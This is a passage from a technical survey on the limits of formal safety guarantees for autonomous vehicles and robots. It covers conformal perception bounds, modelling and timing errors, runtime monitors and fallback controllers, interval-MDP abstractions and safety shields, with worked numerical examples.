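| Every approach has exactly five bad frames, at random positions | 0% | The bound fails at some point in every approach |
| Errors are independent | 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6% | About five bad frames per approach on average |
| All frames in an approach are good or all are bad | 95% | One approach in 20 is bad throughout |

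The 95% figure for a single frame is compatible with all three cases, and it does not limit how large an error outside the bound can be. The last case is by far the most likely to produce a fully accurate approach, but it may be the most dangerous, because in a bad approach the controller never receives an accurate estimate that would let it recover. Scattered errors may do little harm, but a proof that requires the bound to hold in every frame does not cover them.

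One remedy is to lower the failure rate allowed for each frame. The chance that at least one of 100 bounds fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failing, however the frames depend on each other. A failure rate of 0.05% per frame therefore gives at least a 95% chance that all the bounds hold throughout the approach. But by the formula for k, this rate requires at least 1,999 calibration approaches, and with exactly 1,999, the bound for each frame is the largest calibration error recorded for that frame.

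Treating the whole approach as one observation is usually better. Engineers record the largest error in each calibration approach and apply conformal prediction to those maxima. For 95% coverage of the whole approach, 19 calibration approaches are enough, though the bound is then the largest of the 19 maxima and may be too wide to use. Only complete runs have to be exchangeable. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) uses this method and notes that errors within a run may therefore depend on one another and on the vehicle's history.

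A single bound for the whole run can still be needlessly loose in most places if perception is poor in only a few. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) divide the states into regions and calculate a bound for each. They split the permitted 5% failure probability among the regions, so all the bounds hold at once in at least 95% of runs. A conventional verifier then calculates every state the system could reach if the bounds hold.

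The method was tested on a simulated car that must gain momentum to climb a hill and estimates its position from blurred images. With seven regions, the sets of reachable positions were about 21% smaller in total than with the best method whose bounds varied over time, but the calculation took 256 hours instead of 48. The bounds held in 95.2% of 2,000 test runs. The calibration images had the same blur as the test images, so this result does not show whether the bounds would hold if the camera became blurred after calibration.

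### How the controller changes the images

In a closed loop, the controller's commands affect the next images, so frames within a run are dependent. Complete runs can still be exchangeable if the controller and surroundings stay the same. The guarantee fails when engineers calibrate with one controller and deploy another.

TaxiNet's overall accuracy depends on where the controller steers the aircraft. In the data of Păsăreanu and colleagues, the network identified the position correctly in 84% of images taken near the centre line, but in only 25% of those taken far to the left. If 90% of images come from the centre and 10% from the far left, the overall accuracy is 78%. A new controller that kept the aircraft in each place half the time would reduce this to 55%, even with the same camera, network and weather.

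Even using the conformal bound can cause such a change, which *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) calls closed-loop distribution shift. For example, a robot might record calibration images while following its usual paths around furniture. If engineers then enlarge each obstacle's estimated outline by the bound to allow for perception errors, the robot takes wider paths and sees the furniture from new angles, where its errors may exceed the bound.

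Their solution is to calibrate on whole rooms. For each room, they find how much they would have to enlarge the outlines to cover every obstacle from every position the robot might occupy. Conformal prediction then gives an enlargement that is large enough in a new room with the chosen probability, whatever path the robot takes. They check only a fixed sample of positions, because checking all positions is impossible. In 100 new simulated rooms, the share of runs with a missed obstacle stayed within the permitted limit at every setting. A version that averaged errors over positions exceeded the limit every time. The method assumes that obstacles do not move and that new rooms come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms.

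Pedestrians add another difficulty because they react to the vehicle. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) consider a car whose planned path depends on a safety distance around a pedestrian. A smaller distance leads to a different path, which may change how the pedestrian walks, so the data used to set the distance may no longer apply. Their method limits how much the plan can change at each update and adds the largest resulting change in the pedestrian's path to the safety distance. If calibration gives 1.5 metres and the new plan can shift the pedestrian by at most 0.2 metres, the car uses 1.7 metres. It then collects new data and repeats the process. The method requires a safe initial plan and a known limit on how strongly pedestrians react, which would be hard to establish on a real street.

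Another technique, adaptive conformal prediction, adjusts the bound as new errors arrive. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that the method can follow arbitrary changes in the data but generally gives no probabilistic guarantee for the controller.

### New weather and new places

Perception can also get worse when the surroundings change. One precaution is to estimate error rates separately for each condition, as *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) does, so that averaging with daylight results does not hide a high error rate at dusk. The estimates cover only the conditions engineers thought to include.

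In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) measure whether an existing proof is still relevant in a new environment. They first set a range of possible rates for each perception error and calculate the lowest probability of safe behaviour across those ranges. They then record runs in the new environment and estimate the probability that its error rates fall within those ranges. If the first figure is 95% and the second is 90%, engineers can be 90% confident that the system behaves safely there at least 95% of the time.

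In simulated tests, the second figure reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones. The calculation starts from a prior belief about the new error rates, so with few runs the result depends partly on that prior. It also requires recordings of the true state in the new environment, which engineers cannot collect for weather or places the vehicle has not yet encountered.

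## Differences between modelled and real dynamics

A vehicle may not move as a closed-loop proof predicts, even when its controller knows exactly where it is. The proof models the physical world with equations of motion, a set of disturbances and a timing model. The equations give the next state as f(x, u, w), where x is the current state, u is the command and w is a disturbance from the set. The timing model specifies when the controller reads its sensors and when its commands take effect. The proof applies to the real vehicle only if, at every step, some w in the set makes f(x, u, w) equal the vehicle's actual next state.

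### How modelling errors enter a proof

Reachability tools include the disturbance when they compute the set of possible states at each step. If a robot starts within 0.1 metres of a known position and the disturbance can move it by up to 0.02 metres per step, the set of possible positions extends 0.12 metres either way after one step and 0.14 after two, unless feedback shrinks it.

A barrier function avoids calculating these sets. It gives each state a number h that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative in unsafe states. The controller may use only commands for which

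dh/dt ≥ −κh

for some positive constant κ. This lets h fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. Suppose a robot must stay 5 metres from a wall and sets its approach speed v directly. If p is its distance from the wall, then h = p − 5 and dh/dt = −v. With κ = 1 per second, the condition is v ≤ h. If the real speed can exceed the command by up to 0.5 metres per second, the condition becomes v ≤ h − 0.5. If the error is actually 0.8, a robot that always drives as fast as this condition allows will end up 0.3 metres inside the forbidden zone.

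Li and colleagues' survey of assumptions uses separate labels for physical dynamics, model fidelity, actuators, timing and other agents. Unmodelled dynamics are effects that the equations omit, and engineers usually cover them by enlarging the disturbance set. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, train a network to bound the gap between a mathematical model and a detailed simulator, with a guarantee that the bound holds over the whole state space. They tried the method on a pendulum and a wheeled robot. The bound doesn't cover differences between the simulator and the hardware, so these need a separate allowance.

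Parameters such as mass and friction also drift. A proof can let a parameter take any value in an interval, or treat the effect of a wrong value as a disturbance. Lützow and colleagues took the second approach for a simulated pendulum that was 5% longer than in its model, and the resulting uncertainty sets covered at least about 98% of new runs.

A barrier condition may be impossible to satisfy because it demands more steering or braking than the vehicle can deliver. *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (2026) simulates a 45-tonne mining truck whose steering angle changes by at most 6 degrees per second, up to a limit of 30 degrees. At 10 metres per second, the truck travels 50 metres in the five seconds it takes to turn the wheels from straight ahead to that limit. A proof that treats steering as instantaneous would allow the truck too close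 to an obstacle. The steering angle has to be part of the state, and the safe set has to exclude states from which the truck can no longer turn in time.

At 20 metres per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds before braking uses up 2 metres of a car's safety margin. If the delay varies (jitter), the proof has to allow for the longest delay. Some of the delay is mechanical. On the brake test bench that Lützow and colleagues used, the hydraulic unit took 0.14 seconds to respond to a command, during which a car at the same speed would travel 2.8 metres.

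The delay added by computation varies widely between controllers. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) ran controllers with two hidden layers of 2 to 32 neurons on a microcontroller. The slowest took 259 microseconds per command, during which a car at 20 metres per second moves about 5 millimetres, and the jitter was below 25 nanoseconds. Diffusion controllers, which produce a motion by refining random noise in many steps, can be far slower. In *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge*, Grover, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) report that simple versions often run at only one or two updates per second on a robot's own computer. The same car would travel 10 to 20 metres between updates. One method speeds such a controller up from about 1.5 to more than 60 updates per second. Grover and colleagues also list sources of jitter that a proof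 with a fixed time step leaves out, including the operating system's scheduling, the alignment of data from different sensors, and processors that slow down as they heat up.

Engineers can include a delay in a reachable set by adding recent values to the state. The brake model stores nine pressure values, which increases its variables from two, pressure and friction, to ten. A barrier-function controller can instead predict the state when its command will take effect and apply the condition to that predicted state. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) simulates this for a car following another car. When the controller uses the exact delay, the car's speed and safety margin match those of a car without delay. The paper also simulates a controller that uses half the true delay. With a true delay of 0.1 seconds at 20 metres per second, that mistake would leave 1 metre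 of travel out of the prediction. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) addresses linear systems in which engineers do not know how many steps pass before a command affects the quantity they want to limit.

A proof also needs bounds on how other agents move. It might assume, for example, that the car in front brakes at no more than 10 metres per second squared. If a pedestrian can move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction, a car that plans three seconds ahead has to avoid a circle with a radius of 6 metres. On many streets, that circle covers the whole road and leaves no safe path.

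These allowances add up. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, and a proof assumes that both start braking at the same instant at 8 metres per second squared. Each stops in 25 metres, so in the model they need no gap. The table shows the gap they need if the assumptions are slightly wrong.

| Source of error | What really happens | Extra gap |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The following car starts braking 0.1 seconds late | 2.0 m |
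| Jitter | The delay is sometimes 0.05 seconds longer | 1.0 m |
| Unmodelled dynamics | Its braking force builds up evenly over 0.2 seconds | 2.0 m |
| Parameter drift | Its worn brakes reach only 7.5 m/s² | 1.7 m |
| Other agents | The car in front brakes at 10 m/s² | 5.0 m |

If all five happen at once, the cars need a gap of 11.7 metres.

### Planning on a simple model

A detailed model of a vehicle is often too slow to plan with, so many robots plan a path using a simple model, such as a point that can move in any direction. A separate tracking controller then makes the real vehicle follow the path. If engineers can prove that the controller always keeps the vehicle within distance e of the path, they enlarge every obstacle by e plus the vehicle's radius. Any path that avoids the enlarged obstacles then keeps the vehicle clear of the real ones.

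Suppose the tracker removes a tenth of the existing error at each step and model errors add at most 0.03 metres. The error recursion for abstractions then gives e = 0.03/(1 − 0.9) = 0.3 metres. A robot with a radius of 0.2 metres can plan a path through a gap of 1.2 metres, because enlarging the obstacle on each side by 0.5 metres (the radius plus e) leaves a strip 0.2 metres wide. If model errors can add 0.045 metres per step, e rises to 0.45 metres and the enlarged obstacles overlap, so the planner has to find another route.

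Engineers might assume 0.03 when the true figure is 0.045. The planner would then still choose the gap, and a robot following the edge of the strip could need 0.15 metres more room than it has. The tracker's proof also assumes that the error starts within the bound. Once the error exceeds e, the proof no longer guarantees that the tracker will recover, although it may still do so.

Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, apply this design to networks that generate paths from inputs such as images or written instructions. These planners often have millions of parameters, far too many for a closed-loop proof. Nath and colleagues therefore treat each path as a fixed list of points and verify only the tracker, which has at most 100 neurons. Their method works as follows:

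1. Generate a path and discard it if it hits an obstacle or misses the goal.
2. For each of 100 time steps, compute a box that contains every state the vehicle could reach while tracking the path, for all starting states in a region and all disturbances in a set.
3. Store the path if no box touches an obstacle and the last box lies inside the goal.
4. In operation, ask the planner for a new path, but follow the stored path that is most similar to it.

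The boxes replace the single bound e, so they can be small wherever tracking is accurate. Computing them before operation took about two minutes for a drone moving in a vertical plane and 36 minutes for one moving in three dimensions with 12 state variables. If the obstacles move, checking the stored boxes against the new positions takes about 0.12 seconds.

In simulation, 78.5% of 126 paths from a diffusion planner were safe when the drone flew them without feedback, and 94.4% with the tracker. For 108 paths from another type of generative planner, the figures were 68.5% and 81.5%. When a vision-language model planned the paths for a wheeled robot, only 16% of 50 trials were safe even with the tracker. The stored paths were safe in every case the proof covers. Sampling is a poor substitute for the boxes because it can miss rare collisions, which occurred only seven times in a million simulations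 of one path.

That 100% safety rate holds only if disturbances stay within bounds that Nath and colleagues assume are known in advance. For the planar drone, disturbances could change some state variables by up to 0.25 per step in the proof based on physical equations, but by only 0.01 in the proof based on a learned model. The second proof applies to a real drone only if the learned model's errors also fit within 0.01. In two hardware demonstrations, a wheeled robot stayed inside its boxes. This is encouraging, but two successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 78%.

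### Measuring the gap with conformance tests

A conformance test gives the model and the machine the same commands and checks whether the measurements stay within the model's predictions. Lützow and colleagues recorded eight stops on their test bench from the equivalent of 100 kilometres per hour, with brakes that were cold, hot, wet or corroded. When they fitted a conventional model to each stop, the parameter for how strongly the pressure responds to a command ranged from 2.2 to 4.1, so no single value described all the conditions well. A model with uncertainty sets fitted to six of the stops also covered the other two.

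They then doubled one gain in the software that controls the pressure and recorded another stop. Between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, the old model no longer fully covered the measurements. A software update had made the model wrong, although the brake itself was unchanged. Engineers would have to repeat the safety analysis after enlarging the uncertainty sets.

The number of tests limits what such a model can guarantee. If m tests determine n uncertainty bounds, the average probability that the model covers a new test is at least

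1 − n/(m + 1),

provided that the new test is exchangeable with the old ones. Six bounds fitted to six stops give only 14%, and a guarantee of 95% would take 119 stops. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that eight tests are too few for a useful guarantee. All eight also used the same braking command, so more tests of the same kind would not cover gentler or repeated braking.

Lützow and colleagues obtained a stronger result with data from an industrial robot. They fitted seven bounds to 200 half-second recordings. The formula guarantees average coverage of about 97%, and the model covered about 98% of new recordings. The guarantee applies to half-second movements and does not hold if operating conditions change, for example if the robot carries a heavier load.

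### Verified controllers on real machines

A controller that passes a check in simulation may still fail on hardware, and the best controller in simulation may not be the best on hardware. Cao and colleagues trained controllers for a quadrotor and for a cart that balances a pole. Each controller had to pass a statistical check on simulated runs, which established with 99% confidence that at most 1% of such runs would break a safety limit or miss a performance target. They compared a plain controller, which was a network alone, with a residual controller, which added a network's output to that of a fixed linear controller based on an approximate model.

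The residual design did better than the plain design in simulation but worse on the real quadrotor. In the quadrotor check, the residual design passed at all five network sizes, whether the controller issued 50 or 100 commands per second. The plain design passed at three sizes at the lower rate and four at the higher. The residual controller also did better in the manufacturer's more detailed simulator. On the real quadrotor, the plain controller completed a course of waypoints, but the residual controller crashed at both rates.

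Cao and colleagues attribute the crashes to differences between the quadrotor and the model behind the linear controller. The training simulations included random errors in sensor readings and commands, but these tend to average out, whereas a wrong model can push the controller in the same direction at every step.

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) tested a linear controller of this kind without a neural network. The controller's stability proof ignores any difference between the linear model and the real dynamics. In the manufacturer's simulator, it performed about as well as two neural controllers. On the real quadrotor it was slower, and it failed when a powerful fan disturbed the air, while both neural controllers finished the course. This failure does not contradict the proof, which did not cover the fan's disturbance.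 Both studies show that moving to hardware can reverse a ranking of controllers, but they used the same type of quadrotor, so they do not show how often this happens.

An earlier experiment with a small racing car found a different cause of failure. *Case Study* (2019) formally verified several neural controllers that steer using a laser scanner, then drove them on a real track. The car was safe in roughly 90% of runs when all reflective surfaces were covered, but crashed more often when they were uncovered. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains that metal surfaces deflected the laser beams, so walls appeared to have gaps. A larger disturbance bound on the car's motion would not have covered these errors.

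The proof model can also differ from the simulator. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) analysed two networks that had driven flawlessly in simulation and found many counterexamples in a formal model. It traced the faults to choices in the simulator, such as how other drivers behave and which starting situations are sampled. The paper favours the formal model because a specification document supported it, but warns that in other projects the formal model may be wrong instead.

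### Monitors and fallback controllers

While a vehicle is operating, a program can monitor whether its motion still fits the plant model. This monitor checks the motion after each command, whereas a controller monitor checks commands before they are carried out. The plant model monitor uses the previous state and command to compute the set of next states that the model allows, and raises an alarm if the new measurement lies outside that set. The set has to allow for sensor error, or the monitor will raise false alarms.

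Sensor error also slows detection. Suppose a proof allows a car's acceleration to differ from the command by up to 0.5 metres per second squared, and a sensor measures the car's speed every 0.05 seconds with an error of up to 0.05 metres per second. A fault then makes the car accelerate at 2 metres per second squared when the command is to hold its speed. The difference between two readings can be wrong by up to 0.1 metres per second, so over t seconds the monitor must accept a change of up to 0.5t + 0.1. The faulty car shows a change of at least 2t − 0.1, which is certain to exceed that limit only after 0.13 seconds, or by the third reading. If the fault caused an acceleration of only 0.7 metres per second squared, certain detection would take more than a second.

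A monitor can test only the motion it observes, so it cannot detect weak brakes while the car is cruising. By the time the car brakes hard, it may be too late to do anything else. The proof therefore has to cover weak brakes from the start, or the car has to test its brakes while it still has room to stop.

An alarm is useful only if the vehicle can respond safely. The simplex architecture combines a high-performance main controller, which may be an unverified network, with a simpler fallback controller and a program that switches between them. Engineers compute the set of states from which the fallback is proved to keep the vehicle safe. The program leaves the main controller active only if every state the vehicle could reach before the fallback takes effect lies in that set. Otherwise it switches to the fallback, even if no monitor has raised an alarm.

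The car with the acceleration fault shows why this rule has to look ahead. It is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second, and its fallback brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Detection takes up to 0.2 seconds, including the wait for the first reading after the fault begins, and the brakes take another 0.14 seconds to respond. By then the car has travelled 6.9 metres and reached 20.7 metres per second, and it needs another 35.6 metres to stop. It must therefore be at least 42.6 metres away when the fault begins. If it is only 35 metres away, it hits the obstacle at about 9.5 metres per second, even though the monitor correctly detects the fault and the fallback brakes as designed.

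An alarm means that the plant is not behaving as the model predicts. If both controllers' proofs rely on the same disturbance bound, the event that triggers the switch may also invalidate the fallback's proof. Engineers can prove the fallback safe under wider bounds, for example by assuming weaker brakes, but the system must then switch earlier. A simple controller is not always a safe fallback. In the quadrotor tests with the fan, the controller that failed was the linear one with a stability proof, which an engineer might well have chosen as the fallback.

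## Violation risk left by synthesised controllers and shields

Some disturbances have no useful upper limit. A gust strong enough to push a drone into a wall may be very unlikely, but no controller could withstand every possible gust. Engineers can instead synthesise a controller and prove that it keeps the system safe with at least a certain probability. The remaining risk depends on the probability of violation that the proof allows, on errors in the abstraction, and on whether the data used to build the abstraction were representative.

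### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a finite transition system with a probability for each possible next state, given the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. For a fixed policy, a program can calculate the probability that a run reaches a goal without first entering an unsafe state.

An interval MDP gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single number. To get a guarantee, the program assumes that an opponent picks probabilities from these ranges at every step to make failure as likely as possible. A robust policy maximises the probability of success against this opponent.

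Suppose a drone has to leave a building by a narrow or a wide route. At each attempt it gets out, stays where it is or hits a wall:

| Route | Gets out | Stays | Hits a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, best estimate | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Narrow, range | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.15 to 0.38 | 0 to 0.05 |
| Wide, best estimate | 0.40 | 0.585 | 0.015 |
| Wide, range | 0.38 to 0.42 | 0.56 to 0.61 | 0.013 to 0.017 |

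If each attempt succeeds with probability p and ends in a collision with probability q, the drone eventually gets out with probability p/(p + q). By the best estimates, this is 97.2% for the narrow route and 96.4% for the wide one, so an ordinary policy takes the narrow route. The opponent gives every outcome its lowest probability, then distributes the remaining probability among the outcomes, starting with the worst. For the narrow route, this gives p = 0.60 and q = 0.05, so the drone gets out with probability 92.3%. The probability for the wide route is 95.7%, so the robust policy takes that route.

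### From a noisy system to a guaranteed probability

Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, build interval MDPs for systems whose noise they know only from samples. One step of the system is

x_next = A·x + B·u + q + w

where x is the state, u the command, q a known disturbance and w the noise. The matrices A and B are also known. The method works as follows:

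1. Divide a bounded part of the state space into regions, and make each region a state of the MDP. One extra state represents everything outside and counts as failure.
2. For each region, define an action that aims for its centre, so that without noise the next state would be exactly that point. The action is available in a region only if some permitted command achieves this from every state in the region.
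3. Collect N samples of the noise from a simulator or past data. Add each sample to the target point and count how many results land in each region.
4. Convert each count into a range that contains the true probability with confidence 1 − β.
5. Calculate the robust policy and its lower bound on the probability of success. If the bound is too low, collect more samples and repeat, unless even the upper bound is below the required probability.
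6. In operation, find the region that contains the current state, look up the policy's action, and compute the command that aims for its target.

Because of step 2, the next state is always the target point plus noise, wherever in the region the system started. All the states in a region therefore behave alike, and no discretisation error builds up over time. However, an action is unavailable throughout a region if even one state there cannot reach the target. The published method also covers only linear systems.

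Badings and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone that had to reach a goal within 64 steps in turbulence. With 3,200 or more samples, the method guaranteed a success probability of at least 75%, and the success rates in simulation were never below the guarantees. They also tried an ordinary MDP that treated the sampled frequencies as exact, but its policies succeeded much less often than calculated. A program that searches for the best policy tends to favour actions whose success the samples happen to overestimate, so small sampling errors can lead to a large error in the result.

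The interval method assigns zero probability to any region where no sample lands, so its guarantee does not account for gusts too rare to appear in the samples. At 95% confidence, 3,200 samples without an event are compatible with a probability of up to about 0.09% per step, which would add up to almost 6% over 64 steps.

### Unknown dynamics

Later methods need less knowledge of the system. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to nonlinear systems with additive noise. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) requires only noisy records of states, commands and next states, together with a Lipschitz bound, which limits how far apart two nearby states can be one step later under the same command and noise.

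*DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) turned this method into a general tool. It samples transitions from a simulator and draws a box around each recorded next state. The box is large enough to contain the next state from anywhere else in the starting region under the same noise. DARSY counts the boxes that lie entirely inside the target region to get the lower end of a probability range, and all the boxes that touch the region to get the upper end. The ranges therefore account for both discretisation error and sampling error.

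These boxes can be too large to be useful. In DARSY's pendulum example, each region covers about 0.031 radians of angle and 0.08 radians per second of speed. With the Lipschitz bounds given for the pendulum, every box is at least 0.044 radians wide, so no box fits inside a single region and every lower bound is zero. DARSY can also calculate ranges for blocks of neighbouring regions. A block three regions wide covers 0.094 radians and can contain a whole box, which limits how much probability the opponent can move elsewhere.

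DARSY also accounts for transitions missing from its data. It uses a first batch of samples to select the regions the system is likely to reach, and an independent second batch to bound the probability of landing anywhere else. It counts that probability as failure. Rare gusts therefore lower the guaranteed probability even if they never appear in the data.

The number of ranges grows quickly with the number of state variables. Nazeri, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, reduce this number by estimating each variable separately. With four variables and 20 intervals for each, an ordinary interval MDP needs 160,000 ranges for each state and action, one per possible next state, while the factored version needs 80. In tests on five simulated systems at 95% confidence, factoring raised the guaranteed probability by up to 25 percentage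 points and cut memory use by a factor of up to 23.

This method assumes that the noise in each variable is independent. Suppose a drone hits an obstacle only if the wind pushes it far off course both sideways and downwards in the same step, and each of these has a probability of 1%. The method would put the probability of a collision at 0.01% per step, but if the same gusts cause both, it can be as high as 1%.

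All of these methods also depend on a correct Lipschitz bound or correct equations. The samples must represent the real machine, and a guarantee based on a simulator's samples applies only to that simulator. Badings and colleagues note that DARSY's techniques would also work with experimental data, and that the calculated bound is sound apart from floating-point errors, which the tool does not account for.

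### Accepted risk, abstraction error and confidence

In another test by Badings and colleagues (2023), a spacecraft has to reach a target within 16 steps without hitting another satellite. The abstraction has 158,125 regions. The probability of success is guaranteed, with 95% confidence, to be at least 56%, and the success rate in simulation is 74%.

The policy has a failure probability of about 26% even if the model is exactly right, though the noise in this test was deliberately strong and failure includes not arriving in time. The guarantee allows for failure in up to 44% of runs. The 18-point difference comes from the width of the probability ranges and from merging similar states to save memory, which make the guarantee more cautious without making the spacecraft more likely to fail.

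The 95% confidence means that if engineers repeated the whole procedure many times with new samples, all the probability ranges would be correct in at least 95% of cases. In the other cases, the true success probability could be below 56%, and the method does not limit how far below. The 95% is not a success rate, and flying the spacecraft more often with the same policy does not average out an error in the ranges.

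Raising the confidence takes fairly few extra samples. The spacecraft test has about 6.4 million ranges to get right, so it uses β = 7.86 × 10⁻⁹ for each one to reach 95% confidence overall. By a formula that Nazeri and colleagues give for their comparison of sample sizes, lowering the overall chance of a wrong range from 5% to one in a million would take only about 58% more samples. Halving the width of the ranges would take four times the original number.

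Proving a very low violation probability takes far more samples. Keeping the total risk over 1,000 steps below 0.1% requires a risk per step of about one in a million. At the β used for the spacecraft, proving this from samples alone would take roughly 19 million without a failure, while the largest spacecraft test used 20,000. Engineers can avoid needing so many only with additional knowledge, such as a physical limit on the noise.

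### Abstraction error over a long run

An abstraction may also predict slightly wrong probabilities because it simplifies the dynamics. Haesaert, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate (2016), in *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations*, extend simulation relations to this case with two tolerances, ε for outputs and δ for probabilities. In an approximate probabilistic simulation, a set of pairs of abstract and real states meets these conditions:

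- The outputs of paired states differ by at most ε.
- For every abstract command, there is a real command after which the next two states also form a pair, with a probability of at least 1 − δ.
- The initial states form a pair with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

The second condition compares the systems under a joint distribution that preserves each system's own probabilities. For example, both systems might receive the same random gust at each step.

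Let p be the probability that the abstraction satisfies the constraint with a margin of ε over time steps 0 to N. Haesaert and colleagues prove that a controller for the full system exists with which

probability of satisfying the constraint ≥ p − γ, where γ = 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ⁺¹.

Suppose p = 0.999 and δ = 0.00001. Over 1,000 steps, γ is about 0.00995, so the guaranteed probability for the full system is about 0.989. The violation risk could be 1.1% instead of the 0.1% proved for the abstraction. The next table shows how this changes with the length of the run, if p stays at 0.999 and the controller takes ten steps per second:

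| Steps | Duration | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 seconds | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 1 minute 40 seconds | 0.989 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 0.904 |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 0.367 |

These figures are pessimistic because the theorem treats every loss of the pairing as a violation. In practice, the system would then switch to a recovery controller, which might well keep it safe. The theorem holds for any recovery controller, so using a better one reduces the real risk without improving the guarantee.

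One source of δ is noise that the abstraction cuts off. If the noise follows a normal distribution and the abstraction ignores anything beyond 4.4 standard deviations, δ is about 0.00001. Real gusts may exceed that cut-off more often than a normal distribution predicts. If they do so once in 10,000 steps instead of once in 100,000, the guarantee over 1,000 steps falls from 0.989 to 0.904.

Engineers can often reduce δ by accepting a larger ε, but the abstraction must then satisfy the constraint with a wider margin. *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems* (2018) includes both tolerances when calculating the policy, so its lower bound applies to every real system that has this relation to the abstraction.

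Certificates do not require a finite abstraction. Abate describes certificates based on supermartingales, quantities whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. Suppose a supermartingale V is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If V starts at 0.001, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.001, however long the system runs. If modelling errors let the expected value rise by up to 0.00001 per step, the bound after 1,000 steps is 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011, almost the same as in the previous calculation.

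### Learned abstractions of reinforcement-learning policies

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, often in an environment that simple equations can't describe. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez describe a way to verify such policies in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021). Their method learns an encoder that maps each real state to one of finitely many latent states, and a Markov decision process over those latent states. It then distils the original policy into a simpler one that acts on latent states and that a model checker can verify.

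The quality of the abstraction depends on how well the latent MDP predicts the next latent state. The transition loss L measures the average distance between the predicted distribution and the one the environment produces. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024), which extends this work to combinations of policies for smaller tasks, gives the bound

average of |real value − latent value| ≤ γL/(1 − γ).

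Here γ is a discount factor, unrelated to the γ in the previous formula. The value of a state is the probability of success from there, with later successes counting for less. If γ = 0.99 and L = 0.001, the average gap is at most 0.099. If γ = 0.999, the bound rises to 0.999, which is almost uninformative because values lie between 0 and 1. A discount factor closer to 1 gives more weight to the distant future, so prediction errors have more time to add up.

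The average weights each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run. In a learned abstraction, a dangerous state that makes up 0.1% of visits could therefore have a gap of 1, meaning that the latent model predicts certain success where the real system always fails, and add only 0.001 to the average. An approximate probabilistic simulation, as used in *Automata-based Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Systems* (2021), is stricter because the limit δ must hold at every step and for every abstract state.

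A bound on the average gap gives a weaker bound for individual states. If the policy spends a fraction r of its time in a state, the gap there is at most the average gap divided by r. Suppose every episode begins in the same state and lasts 100 steps, so r = 0.01. An average gap of 0.099 then allows a gap of up to 9.9 in the starting state, which is too large to guarantee anything. To get a bound of 0.099 for that state, L would have to be 0.00001, a hundred times smaller.

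Engineers can estimate L, with a stated confidence, from samples of the real environment. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) trains the latent model to make these bounds small. The method assumes that the states the policy visits settle into a stable long-run pattern. Like measured perception errors, the bound depends on which policy is in control, so a proof about the distilled policy doesn't cover the original network.

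### Shields

A shield checks an unverified controller's commands and replaces any that could lead to a violation, as the controller monitors for control envelopes do. Engineers need only a model of the physical system and a set of safe states to build one.

Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, build shields from a finite abstraction that over-approximates the system. A simple car shows how the construction works. The car is d metres from a wall and moves v metres per step. At each step, the controller can reduce v by 1, keep it or increase it by 1, and the car then moves v metres. The algorithm first removes every state from which all commands hit the wall immediately. Next it removes every state from which all commands either hit the wall or lead to a removed state, and it repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining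 states are those with

d ≥ v(v − 1)/2.

The shield allows a command only if it leads to one of these states. At d = 6 and v = 2, the car may accelerate, because it will then be 3 metres away at a speed of 3 and can stop exactly at the wall. At d = 5, the shield blocks the same command, although a collision would still be several steps away. This is a deterministic shield. If the model includes disturbances, such a shield allows only commands that are safe under all of them. It also intervenes as little as possible, replacing a command only when it could take the car out of the safe set.

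Corsi and colleagues studied a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves, so its safe set keeps changing. Calculating a shield for every combination of obstacles would take too long, so they calculate one for each possible obstacle in advance and combine those that apply at a given moment. If one shield allows only a left turn in some state and another allows only a right turn, no command satisfies both, so the algorithm removes that state and blocks commands that could lead to it. The combined shield treats everything beyond the robot's sensor range as unsafe.

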